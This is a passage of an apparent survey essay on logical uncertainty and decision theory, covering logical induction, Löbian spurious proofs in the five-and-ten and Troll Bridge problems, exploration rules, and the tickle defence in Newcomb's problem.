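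Logical induction therefore recommends giving each candidate a probability of 1/10, which must count as ten mistakes under standard theory. This result assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these positions in pi where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If there were such a rule, the prices would come to reflect it.

The prices can also approach certainty before a proof is found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does, and running it on input n takes 2ⁿ days. The theorem-prover needs about a trillion days to confirm the output for input 40. But traders can profit if the prices of such claims stay well below $1, so for large enough n, the market prices "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy began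 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

### What the criterion guarantees

Many of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, because if it swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices also obey the ordinary axioms of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

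Logical inductors are also well calibrated in a qualified sense. If the market prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents and the proportion of truths among them settles down, it settles near 80%. But the proportion may never settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each group is either all true or all false, depending on a digit of pi that is hard to compute. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each sentence, yet there will be times when nearly all the sentences so far have been true, or nearly all false.

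The formal language can describe the algorithm itself, so the market also has prices for sentences about its own prices. When a program can efficiently describe a pattern in those prices, the market's error in pricing sentences about the pattern shrinks to zero. The market also prices self-referential sentences, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the share is worthless. The prices of such sentences approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether a given price will be below it. This result is useful for embedded agents, which have to reason about themselves.

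Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier authors had wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of them, that it is computable and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and found that ten others follow. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logic.

One of the missing properties is impossible for any computable method that, like theirs, becomes logically consistent in the limit. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a universal claim should become certain of it as the instances approach a complete list. Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities with this property in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no algorithm can approximate these probabilities.

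The more serious weakness is that the theorems describe what happens eventually, with only poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. The same holds for any finite number of days, so a reasoner could have absurd beliefs for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion alone therefore does not determine what anyone should believe about a conjecture today. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

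### From belief to choice

A logical inductor produces probabilities but makes no decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea directly to choice. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an available option, estimates the reward, and then observes the actual reward.

Hypotheses take the place of the traders. They are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. A rational agent in this theory must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it unless its recommendations fail to deliver the promised reward.

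Suppose that in every round the agent can take either 5 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some new, remote digit of pi is a 7. If a hypothesis recommends the ticket and estimates its reward as at least 9 cents, the ticket will earn that much on average, so an agent that kept taking the 5 cents would violate the second condition. A hypothesis that estimates at least 20 cents will fail its tests. The agent eventually chooses the ticket and values it at about 10 cents, although it may never have assigned a probability to any statement about pi.

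Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show how to build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to make the next decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn lose money, while a small regular allowance ensures that every hypothesis gets chances to make decisions. The theory also covers games between agents of this kind, which can settle on almost any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself.

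The agent judges options by how they turned out when it chose them, so it does not have to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. But it needs many similar decisions to learn from, and it has to keep trying advice that may be bad. Trying bad advice does little harm if each mistake is small. This approach is less helpful for someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once, or who has an option that would ruin her permanently.

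### Two sets of questions

The philosophers and the computer scientists share a good deal of history, but they were trying to solve different problems. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Good, Savage, Hacking, Gaifman and Garber, and describe Hacking's approach as close to theirs in spirit. Hacking wanted to free the theory of personal probability from an unreasonable demand, and Garber wanted to explain how scientists reason. Both asked what conditions a person's beliefs must meet at a given time. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a procedure that could start with no mathematical knowledge, assign a probability to any sentence, including sentences about itself, and improve without limit.

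Garber considered treating consistency as a goal for the end of inquiry, but found this unattractive because the theorems of probability would then place little constraint on anyone's beliefs before that point. Logical induction takes this approach and partly answers his objection, since its prices come to reflect patterns and logical relations long before proofs are found. But these guarantees, too, hold only after some unknown number of days. Hacking's rule permits some very strange beliefs about pi, but it applies to what a person believes now.

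Neither approach deals with Savage's worry about the time and effort that thinking takes. Garrabrant and colleagues include taking this into account among their 17 properties, but acknowledge that their algorithm does not do so, because it cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about.

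## What happens when an agent can work out its own choice?

What a computer program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the ten-thousandth digit of pi. An agent that is a program, and knows which program it is, could therefore work out its choice in advance. A logically omniscient agent would already know it. But under decision theory an agent should compare its options, and it is hard to say what would follow from an option the agent knows it won't take.

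### Dividing by zero

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and is certain that it will take the ten. It then gives a probability of 0 to taking the five, and also to taking the five and ending up with $5. EDT evaluates the five using the ratio

P(ends up with $5 | takes the five) = P(takes the five & ends up with $5) / P(takes the five) = 0/0

which is undefined. The five is not worth less than the ten in this calculation, because it has no expected utility at all.

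Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should be sure of its choices, though people rarely are. If the program involves no chance and the agent also knows its inputs, the agent assigns probability 0 to all but one of its options in every decision it faces.

CDT's formulas do not divide by the probability of the act, so they avoid the undefined ratio. But they still need a value for what would happen if the program gave an output that it does not give.

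One way to avoid dividing 0 by 0 is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek prefers to treat it as primitive, so that P(B | A) can have a value even when P(A) is 0 or has no value. Someone who is certain she won't drink petrol can still be confident that she falls ill, given that she drinks it.

This gives the rejected option an expected utility, but doesn't determine what that utility should be. An agent that knows its own program could suppose that it had been running a different one, but then the utility depends on what else the other program would do. Or it could suppose that the same program gave a different output. No possible world fits that supposition, so an agent that assigns probabilities to possible worlds cannot distinguish it from any other impossibility.

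### The five-and-ten problem

The problem also arises without probabilities. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which an agent that always takes the larger sum must choose between $5 and $10. The agent reasons that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum, and concludes that it should take the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant turn this into two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world's program returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent's program works as follows:

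1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent returns 5, the world returns x, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and returns 5, although it might seem that the search should find none and the agent should return 10.

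One reason is the meaning of "if" in formal logic. There, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is automatically true whenever A is false. The other reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" from some fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the axioms prove that P is true if it is provable, then they prove P itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. If the axioms could prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, they would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not it was true.

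Now let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will then find a proof in which x = 5 and y = 0.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true automatically.
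5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it leads to $0, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking will not correct the error, because each step of the proof is valid.

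They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. A fairer example would use an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever action the proof favours. This agent would take the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs are short too. Rewriting the world's program in a more complicated but equivalent form makes the face-value proof longer and hardly lengthens the spurious one, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

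A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem arises only because the agent uses the "if" of logic instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". This is a fair diagnosis, and philosophers who defend CDT have long distinguished the two. But the agent still needs another way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

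The problem does not depend on unlimited computing power either. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and a real program has to stop searching at some point, but Critch proved a version for searches with a length limit. He applied it to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the limit, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, both programs find the proof and cooperate. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the puzzle, and all of them got it wrong at first, because each program seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Löbian reasoning therefore helps the agent in this problem, although it costs the agent $5 in the other.

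### Does a little uncertainty help?

A real agent can never be completely sure of its own behaviour, because its hardware might fail. Every probability in the ratio is therefore greater than 0, but the results can still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong.

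Suppose the right path is worth 10 to a healthy agent and the left path 5, but a damaged agent would wreck itself, at a cost of 100. If the agent gives a probability of one in a million to going right, and all of it comes from damage, then

P(wreck | right) = 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1

and going right has an expected utility of −100. The agent goes left, which makes it true that only a damaged agent would go right.

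Making the agent uncertain about which problem it faces does not help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the same spurious proof about the case in which it does.

An agent can still choose the worse option under logical uncertainty, even though a logical inductor doesn't need to know its own output in advance. Garrabrant gives an example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. His agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and takes whichever has the higher expected value under the prices in the inductor's market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets every day that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The bet is cancelled if the agent takes the five. The trader is rich enough to set the price, so the agent always takes the five. Every bet is therefore cancelled, and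 the trader can repeat this forever without losing money.

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a later post on the same line of research, disputes this construction. Once a proof exists that taking the ten pays $10, other traders can bet on that result without limit or risk and overwhelm the rich trader. The post still suggests that changing the order in which proofs appear could make any logical inductor settle on either bill.

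### Learning by random exploration

Another approach, called "epsilon-exploration", is to make the agent take each action with some small probability, usually written ε, so that it can learn what the action leads to. Garrabrant's agent then learns that the ten is worth more, and takes it in all but a small proportion of rounds.

Exploration works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. In the extreme version, known as the "chicken rule", an agent that gives an act a probability of 0 performs it immediately. If an agent follows this rule and has consistent beliefs, it never gives any act a probability of 0, so it never has to divide by zero.

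The obvious drawback is that some actions should never be tried. Demski observes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent that explored this way would eventually press a button that destroyed the world.

A less obvious drawback is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it at random. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would dismiss it as a one-off. An agent that learned from such thefts would conclude that it does better by stealing, even though the interviewer would not hire an agent whose settled policy was to steal.

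Garrabrant gives a version of the two-bill problem that resembles Newcomb's problem. The agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. In exploration rounds, the prediction is therefore the same whichever bill the agent takes, and taking the ten always earns a larger total reward. The agent learns to take the ten almost every time, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward.

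### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule also creates a problem called Troll Bridge. Demski wrote the best-known presentation of it and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a stupid reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and being blown up −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything provable and follows these rules:

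- if it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses;
- if it gives staying a probability of 0, it stays;
- otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The stupid reason is the chicken rule, which makes the agent cross if it gave crossing a probability of 0. If the agent crosses for this reason, the troll blows up the bridge. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

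1. Suppose T is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of T, so it cannot have expected crossing to be better than staying.
3. The only other reason it could have for crossing is the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. Therefore, if T is provable, T is true. The axioms can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove T.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it doesn't cross. Yet the troll does no harm to an agent that crosses because it expects crossing to go well.

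The agent would refuse to cross however confident it was in its own logic, and even if the penalty for being blown up were only 0.000001. So it isn't weighing the risk that its reasoning is inconsistent, though staying put might be reasonable for an agent that thought this fairly likely. Modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory based on provability, avoids the trap in the five-and-ten problem but also refuses to cross.

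Demski and Garrabrant write that rejecting logical omniscience "doesn't eliminate the issue" for agents that know their own actions. Demski makes the same claim about Troll Bridge. He argues that the agent need not know every theorem, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds the relevant one. It might cross safely for years, collecting its reward each time, then find the proof and stop.

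*Passing Troll Bridge* examines this claim for logical inductors, in a version where the troll punishes random exploration. If the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard algorithm seems able to fail too, because traders can bet without limit on a sentence once it has a proof. The post then limits how many shares a trader can buy at once, so that a proof doesn't immediately outweigh every other bet. With this limit and a rich enough trader betting on safe crossings, the agent seems to keep crossing, provided that evidence of explosions doesn't arrive disproportionately early and that an unproved conjecture about gambling holds. The modified algorithm no longer counts as a logical inductor, though the post reports that it keeps all the good properties in the original logical induction paper.

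Demski is right that the problem does not require omniscience, but this does not mean that every limited agent will fail. The outcome depends on how strongly a proof affects the agent's beliefs. Demski dislikes solving the problem by weakening that effect because it seems unprincipled. Following logic more closely should improve an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's choices worse.

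In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that an agent should keep two estimates for each act: what would happen if it did the act, and what to expect on learning that it had done it. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could make a Dutch book against the agent. But the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. In the Troll Bridge problem, if the agent imagines having a proof that crossing is bad, only its estimate for learning that it had crossed has to change. It could still cross, so the step from "provable" to "true" fails. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

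### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for her own acts?

Philosophers reached a similar question in a different way. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn called it absurd for someone to have subjective probabilities for things under her own control. Isaac Levi agreed, and summed up the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person making a choice does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

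Spohn's main argument for the strong thesis assumes, like the Dutch book argument, that a person's probabilities show in the odds at which she will bet. Suppose that having fish is worth 5 to her and having steak is worth 8. She is offered a ticket that costs 16 and pays 20 if she has the fish. If she buys the ticket and orders fish, she gains 4 from the bet and 5 from the meal. The total of 9 is more than the steak is worth, so she should do that. Now suppose the ticket costs 1 and pays 3. The odds are much better, but fish with the ticket is worth only 7, so she should decline it and have the steak. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she could gain and not on the odds, so she seems to have no probability to measure.

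Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that assigning probabilities to one's own acts would leave nothing to choose. If a person prefers steak to fish, she should be willing to pay any price up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if she has steak, because she can buy the ticket and order the steak. If her probabilities match her betting prices, she must be certain that she will have steak. Fish is then no longer a serious possibility, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks that probabilities for one's own acts are useless for deliberation, but not that they are incoherent.

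Hájek replies that a betting price is a bad measure of belief when the bet can affect its own outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. He adds that a person can be sure she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Levi could answer that an ideally rational person would know at once which option is rational, but then, Hájek says, she would have nothing to deliberate about. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that deliberation is "unnecessary for the deductively omniscient". On this point the philosophers' debate depends on the assumption of omniscience, though the participants seldom put it that way.

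The strong thesis also has awkward consequences. A person may think on Monday that she will probably order red wine on Tuesday. On the strong thesis, this probability disappears when she starts to deliberate and reappears when she has decided, though she has learned nothing that would justify either change. If she is certain that her twin will choose as she does, she can't have a probability for the twin's choice either. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, holds that a person who is deliberating gets better evidence about what she'll do from her own will than any onlooker has, and Hájek takes this as a reason to let her have probabilities for her own choices.

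EDT seems to need them, because the ratio formula divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz replies that it needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and that these can exist without the others. But a person with enough opinions about how acts and outcomes are connected may end up with probabilities for her acts anyway. Take Schwarz's two prisoners, each 80% confident that the other will match her choice. Let a be one prisoner's probability that she stays silent, and b her probability that her partner does. If she accepts the 80% figure in both directions,

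a = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)  and  b = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. EDT needs just one of the two directions, so she could avoid this result by having no opinion about the other.

Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is terminological, because the answer depends on what "probability" and "deliberation" mean. This is plausible for the arguments about bets, since Levi and Hájek agree that a person can attach numbers to her options and disagree mainly about whether numbers that don't guide her bets are worth having.

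### How far the two problems overlap

The 0/0 problem arises in both literatures. Researchers who give an agent the chicken rule in effect build in the weak thesis that no option has a probability of 0 or 1. Primitive conditional probabilities would at least make the calculation possible in both cases.

The five-and-ten agent searches for proofs and uses no probabilities, so forbidding it to assign probabilities to its own acts would not stop it from finding the spurious proof. The agent at Troll Bridge has a rule that protects it from 0/0, but it still reasons badly about crossing. Even if Spohn and Levi are right, these agents still need a way to work out what would happen if they did something else. The philosophers in the debate mostly take this for granted, assuming for example that a diner who ordered the white wine would get it.

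Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing the larger of two sums. They use the example because people make this choice easily and nobody can fully explain how. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may think she would have to be blind to do it. Her strange prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option, while the formal agent's is about the better one.

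## Would Newcomb's problem still divide agents who know all of logic?

An agent may know what it wants, what it believes and how it usually decides without having worked out what it will choose. Some defenders of EDT think that this much self-knowledge ends the dispute between EDT and CDT over Newcomb's problem, because an agent who has it learns nothing new from its own act. EDT would then imply that such an agent should take both boxes, as CDT does.

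### The tickle defence

The argument is easiest to follow in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 2,000 have the lesion, and all of them will get cancer but nobody else will. Most people with the lesion crave cigarettes, and most people without it don't. Three quarters of those with the craving smoke, as do a quarter of those without the craving.

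| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 675 | 225 |
| Craving, no lesion | 75 | 25 |
| No craving, lesion | 25 | 75 |
| No craving, no lesion | 225 | 675 |

Of the 1,000 smokers, 700 have the lesion, compared with 300 of the 1,000 non-smokers. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 10 and cancer −100. For someone who knows only these totals, EDT gives

- Smoke: 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −60
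- Don't smoke: −0.3 × 100 = −30

so she should refrain. CDT tells her to smoke, since smoking adds 10 whether or not she has the lesion.

But someone who craves a cigarette presumably notices the craving. Among people with the craving, 675 of the 750 smokers and 225 of the 250 non-smokers have the lesion, which is 90% of each group. Smoking is now worth 10 − 90 = −80 and refraining −90, so smoking is also the better choice under EDT. The craving is evidence of the lesion, but once she knows she has the craving, smoking is no further evidence. The usual term for this is that the craving "screens off" the lesion from the smoking.

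Philosophers call this kind of signal a "tickle". In Newcomb's problem, it might be a twitch in the little finger that the agent feels whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Nobody expects to have such a twitch, but in the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute in the knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle".

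*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains Eells's reasoning. Something about the agent must enable the predictor to foresee her choice. If she is rational, this can affect her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act look best. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about their cause from the act. Jeffrey defended a similar view without assuming a common cause. He held that a person acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who knows what she prefers at that point already knows nearly as much about her partner's choice as she will after acting.

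To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor looks for a disposition to take one box or both, and identifies it correctly 99% of the time. The agent acts on her disposition except for rare slips that nobody can foresee. If she knows that she is disposed to take both boxes, the probability that the opaque box is full is 1% whatever she does:

- One box: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
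- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she knows that she is disposed to take one box, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. EDT recommends both boxes in either case. An evidential decision theorist who discovered a disposition to take one box would therefore have a reason to act against it, so the disposition might not survive her discovery. (The slips keep the probability of each act above 0.)

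José Luis Bermúdez has defended a similar conclusion about realistic cases. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, discusses it with a case in which an evil genius has already given you an envelope containing a cheque, and you can hand over £1,000 or keep it. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay and £1,000 if she predicted that you would not, and her predictions are right 60% of the time. On the usual reading of EDT, paying is worth 0.6 × £1,000,000 + 0.4 × £1,000 − £1,000 = £599,400, and keeping the money £400,600. Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases you could find out all the readily available information about the prediction before you decide, so EDT would also advise you to keep the money.

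Voters may face a choice of this kind, because going to the polls is evidence that like-minded people are going too. Bermúdez accepts that people make such choices, but he counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he thinks they agree about these.

### Can an agent deliberate her way to both boxes?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that an agent who follows EDT may never acquire the self-knowledge that Eells and Jeffrey had in mind. In his model, the agent deliberates gradually, starting with some probability q that she will take both boxes. She raises q when two-boxing has the higher expected utility, lowers it when one-boxing does, and stops when the two are equal. Each change in q is evidence about the prediction, so she recalculates the expected utilities after each one.

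If her act remained equally strong evidence throughout, she would almost always end up taking one box. Skyrms followed Eells in assuming instead that the evidence weakens as she becomes surer of what she will do. Let g be the gap between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes). With the standard payoffs,

EU(one box) − EU(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × g − $1,000

so EDT favours one box whenever g is greater than 0.001. Skyrms assumed only that g shrinks smoothly to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. One formula that behaves this way is g = 3.2 × q × (1 − q), which gives a gap of 0.8 when she is completely undecided.

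Suppose she begins at q = 0.5. One-boxing looks far better, so q falls. The gap narrows as q falls, until at about q = 0.0003 it reaches 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If q fell further, two-boxing would look better and q would rise again. She therefore stays there, almost certain that she will take one box, though in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With this formula, she ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of it.

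At the point where the agent stops, EDT permits either act, while CDT forbids taking one box. So the two theories still disagree even if Eells is right that the correlation vanishes for an agent who is certain what she will do. Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency about deciding, which pushes her away from indecision. Huttegger objects that this changes the theory, because an agent's tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not among the beliefs and preferences that EDT uses.

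Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for adjusting q, but drops the assumption that the gap depends on q alone. In his model the agent continues to learn about her own inclinations for as long as her act is still evidence about the box, even when the two acts are equally good. The two conditional probabilities therefore keep moving toward each other. If they start at 90% and 10% and always add up to 100%, the expected utilities change as follows:

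| Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance if she takes both | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 60% | 40% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 50.05% | 49.95% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

She leans toward one box at first, but reverses after the third row and becomes certain that she will take both. In Skyrms's model, a deliberator whose probabilities reached the third row would stop there. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent should stop thinking just because two acts are tied, when she could still learn something that would break the tie. He also shows that even if she did stop there, the slightest further weakening of the correlation would move her toward taking both boxes.

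The even odds in the last row come from the simplifying assumption that the two probabilities add up to 100%. In the general model the probabilities vary separately, and in one version the agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

This is a good answer to Skyrms, but it assumes that deliberation can uncover nearly everything the predictor knows about the agent's choice. With the standard payoffs, EDT switches to two boxes only when the gap is below a tenth of a percentage point, so the agent will still take one box if the predictor knows even slightly more about her than she can find out by thinking. Huttegger accepts that an agent may reasonably believe that a predictor knows her this well. He says that she then does not see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing based only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule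 she endorses. For such an agent, EDT and CDT may still recommend different choices.

Frank Ramsey made a much stronger claim than Huttegger, that a person's present choice can never be evidence for her about the past, though it can be for other people. This would make EDT two-box in every version of Newcomb's problem. Huttegger thinks a present choice can be evidence about the past when integrity fails.

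### Lewis's reply and the question of who knows more

Lewis answered the tickle defence in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes. He conceded that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". Something other than an agent's beliefs and desires may influence her choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts. It still makes sense to ask what she should do, and Lewis thought she might well face a moderate version of Newcomb's problem.

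Huttegger replies that real people can't always meet CDT's demands either, since they would have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, and considers it a separate question whether anyone can apply them. He adds, following Stalnaker, that an agent may know her own beliefs without being able to put them into words.

This is a fair way to compare two ideals, but Lewis's agent is also a suitable subject for a theory of ideal choice if the ideal concerns logic. Knowing every theorem does not tell an agent ordinary facts about herself, such as how strongly she craves a cigarette or whether a brain scan would reveal something she has never noticed. Lewis's partly rational agent could therefore know all of logic and still be ignorant of herself in the way Newcomb's problem requires.

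The tickle defence also raised the possibility that CDT is unnecessary. If EDT already gives the causal answer in every case that matters, there is little reason to add causal hypotheses to it. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt rejects this criticism and maintains that CDT gives better advice. Lewis's partly rational agent shows why a causal decision theorist might think so. Under CDT, she should take both boxes however little she knows about herself.

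Garrabrant draws a different conclusion from the same argument. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he calls EDT philosophically correct and CDT "an uglier thing that gets the same answer in ideal conditions". He allows that the ordinary versions of the two theories, which act on the agent's latest information, can still disagree in some cases. But he thinks it is hard to make the updateless versions disagree without giving the agent beliefs that break the Bayesian rules, because "Bayesians get the tickle defense". Every real agent has such beliefs, however, and CDT's structure may make it better at reaching the right answer despite them. He and Lewis agree that the two theories give different answers for imperfect agents, but only Lewis takes this as a reason to think CDT is correct.

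Demski, in the same exchange, thinks the answer depends on whether the predictor knows the agent's act better than the agent does. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem many times and learns from the results. If the predictor forecasts her act no better than she does, her knowledge of what she is about to do screens off the prediction, and an EDT agent learns to take both boxes. If the predictor knows better, an EDT agent learns to take only one. Demski expects a CDT agent to do the same, because no experiment she could run would show that her choice has no effect on the box. He admits that this makes contentious assumptions about how a causal decision theorist learns from experience. Most philosophers who defend CDT would reject them, since in the standard problem the agent is told that the prediction lies in the past and that she cannot affect it.

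Huw Price and Yang Liu also think the two theories would agree, but for a different reason. According to Gallow, they argue that an agent in Newcomb's problem should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction. She should then take one box under both theories.

A predictor can be less accurate than the agent and still have information that she lacks. Suppose that she intends to take both boxes, but there is a 5% chance that a hidden tremor will make her hand pick up only one. The predictor can detect the tremor, but identifies her intention correctly only 80% of the time. She can therefore predict her own act with 95% accuracy, and he can predict it with 80% accuracy. If she takes one box, this reveals the tremor, and the probability that the opaque box is full is 80%. If she takes both, it is 20%. Having all of the predictor's relevant information would screen off the prediction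 from her act, but she can predict herself more accurately than he does without having all of that information.

### What else does an omniscient agent know?

An agent who knows all of logic may still not know many ordinary facts, including facts about itself. None of these writers uses the following division of cases, though several discuss some of the cases.

The first case is an agent that knows all of logic but not which program it is running. It knows what every possible program would output on every possible input, but it can't prove which one is running on its own hardware, because that is an empirical fact. Suppose it assigns a probability of 50% to a program that takes one box and 50% to a program that takes both. The predictor has examined the hardware and is right 99% of the time. If the agent takes one box, it learns that it is running the one-boxing program and that the million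 is probably there. EDT and CDT disagree here just as they do in the standard problem, and by the same amounts, even though the agent knows all of logic.

Joyce's definition of Newcomb's problem fits this agent well. As Gallow reports it, each act corresponds to an earlier brain state. The agent is certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was in the corresponding state, and she believes that the state is correlated with the prediction. If she knew which state she had been in, she would know what she was going to do. She therefore can't know which state she was in, but she can still know all of logic.

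This ignorance has to be quite extensive, because if the agent knew its own beliefs, desires and decision rule, it could deduce its choice immediately. Skyrms's and Huttegger's agents learn about themselves gradually, and spend much of their deliberation unsure what they will do. A logically omniscient agent with the same self-knowledge would have no such period of uncertainty. Omniscience therefore makes the tickle defence more powerful than Eells needed it to be, because the agent learns both what its act would reveal and what that act will be.

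An agent that knows both its program and its inputs is in this position, and if the program involves no chance, EDT runs into the 0/0 problem. Pruss (2010) argues in *Causal decision theory and determinism* that CDT has a similar problem. He reads CDT as recommending the act that would be the best news to Fred, an imagined observer who knows everything that causally precedes your choice. But if the world is deterministic, Fred already knows what you will do, so it makes no sense to ask how he would take the news that you had done something else. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

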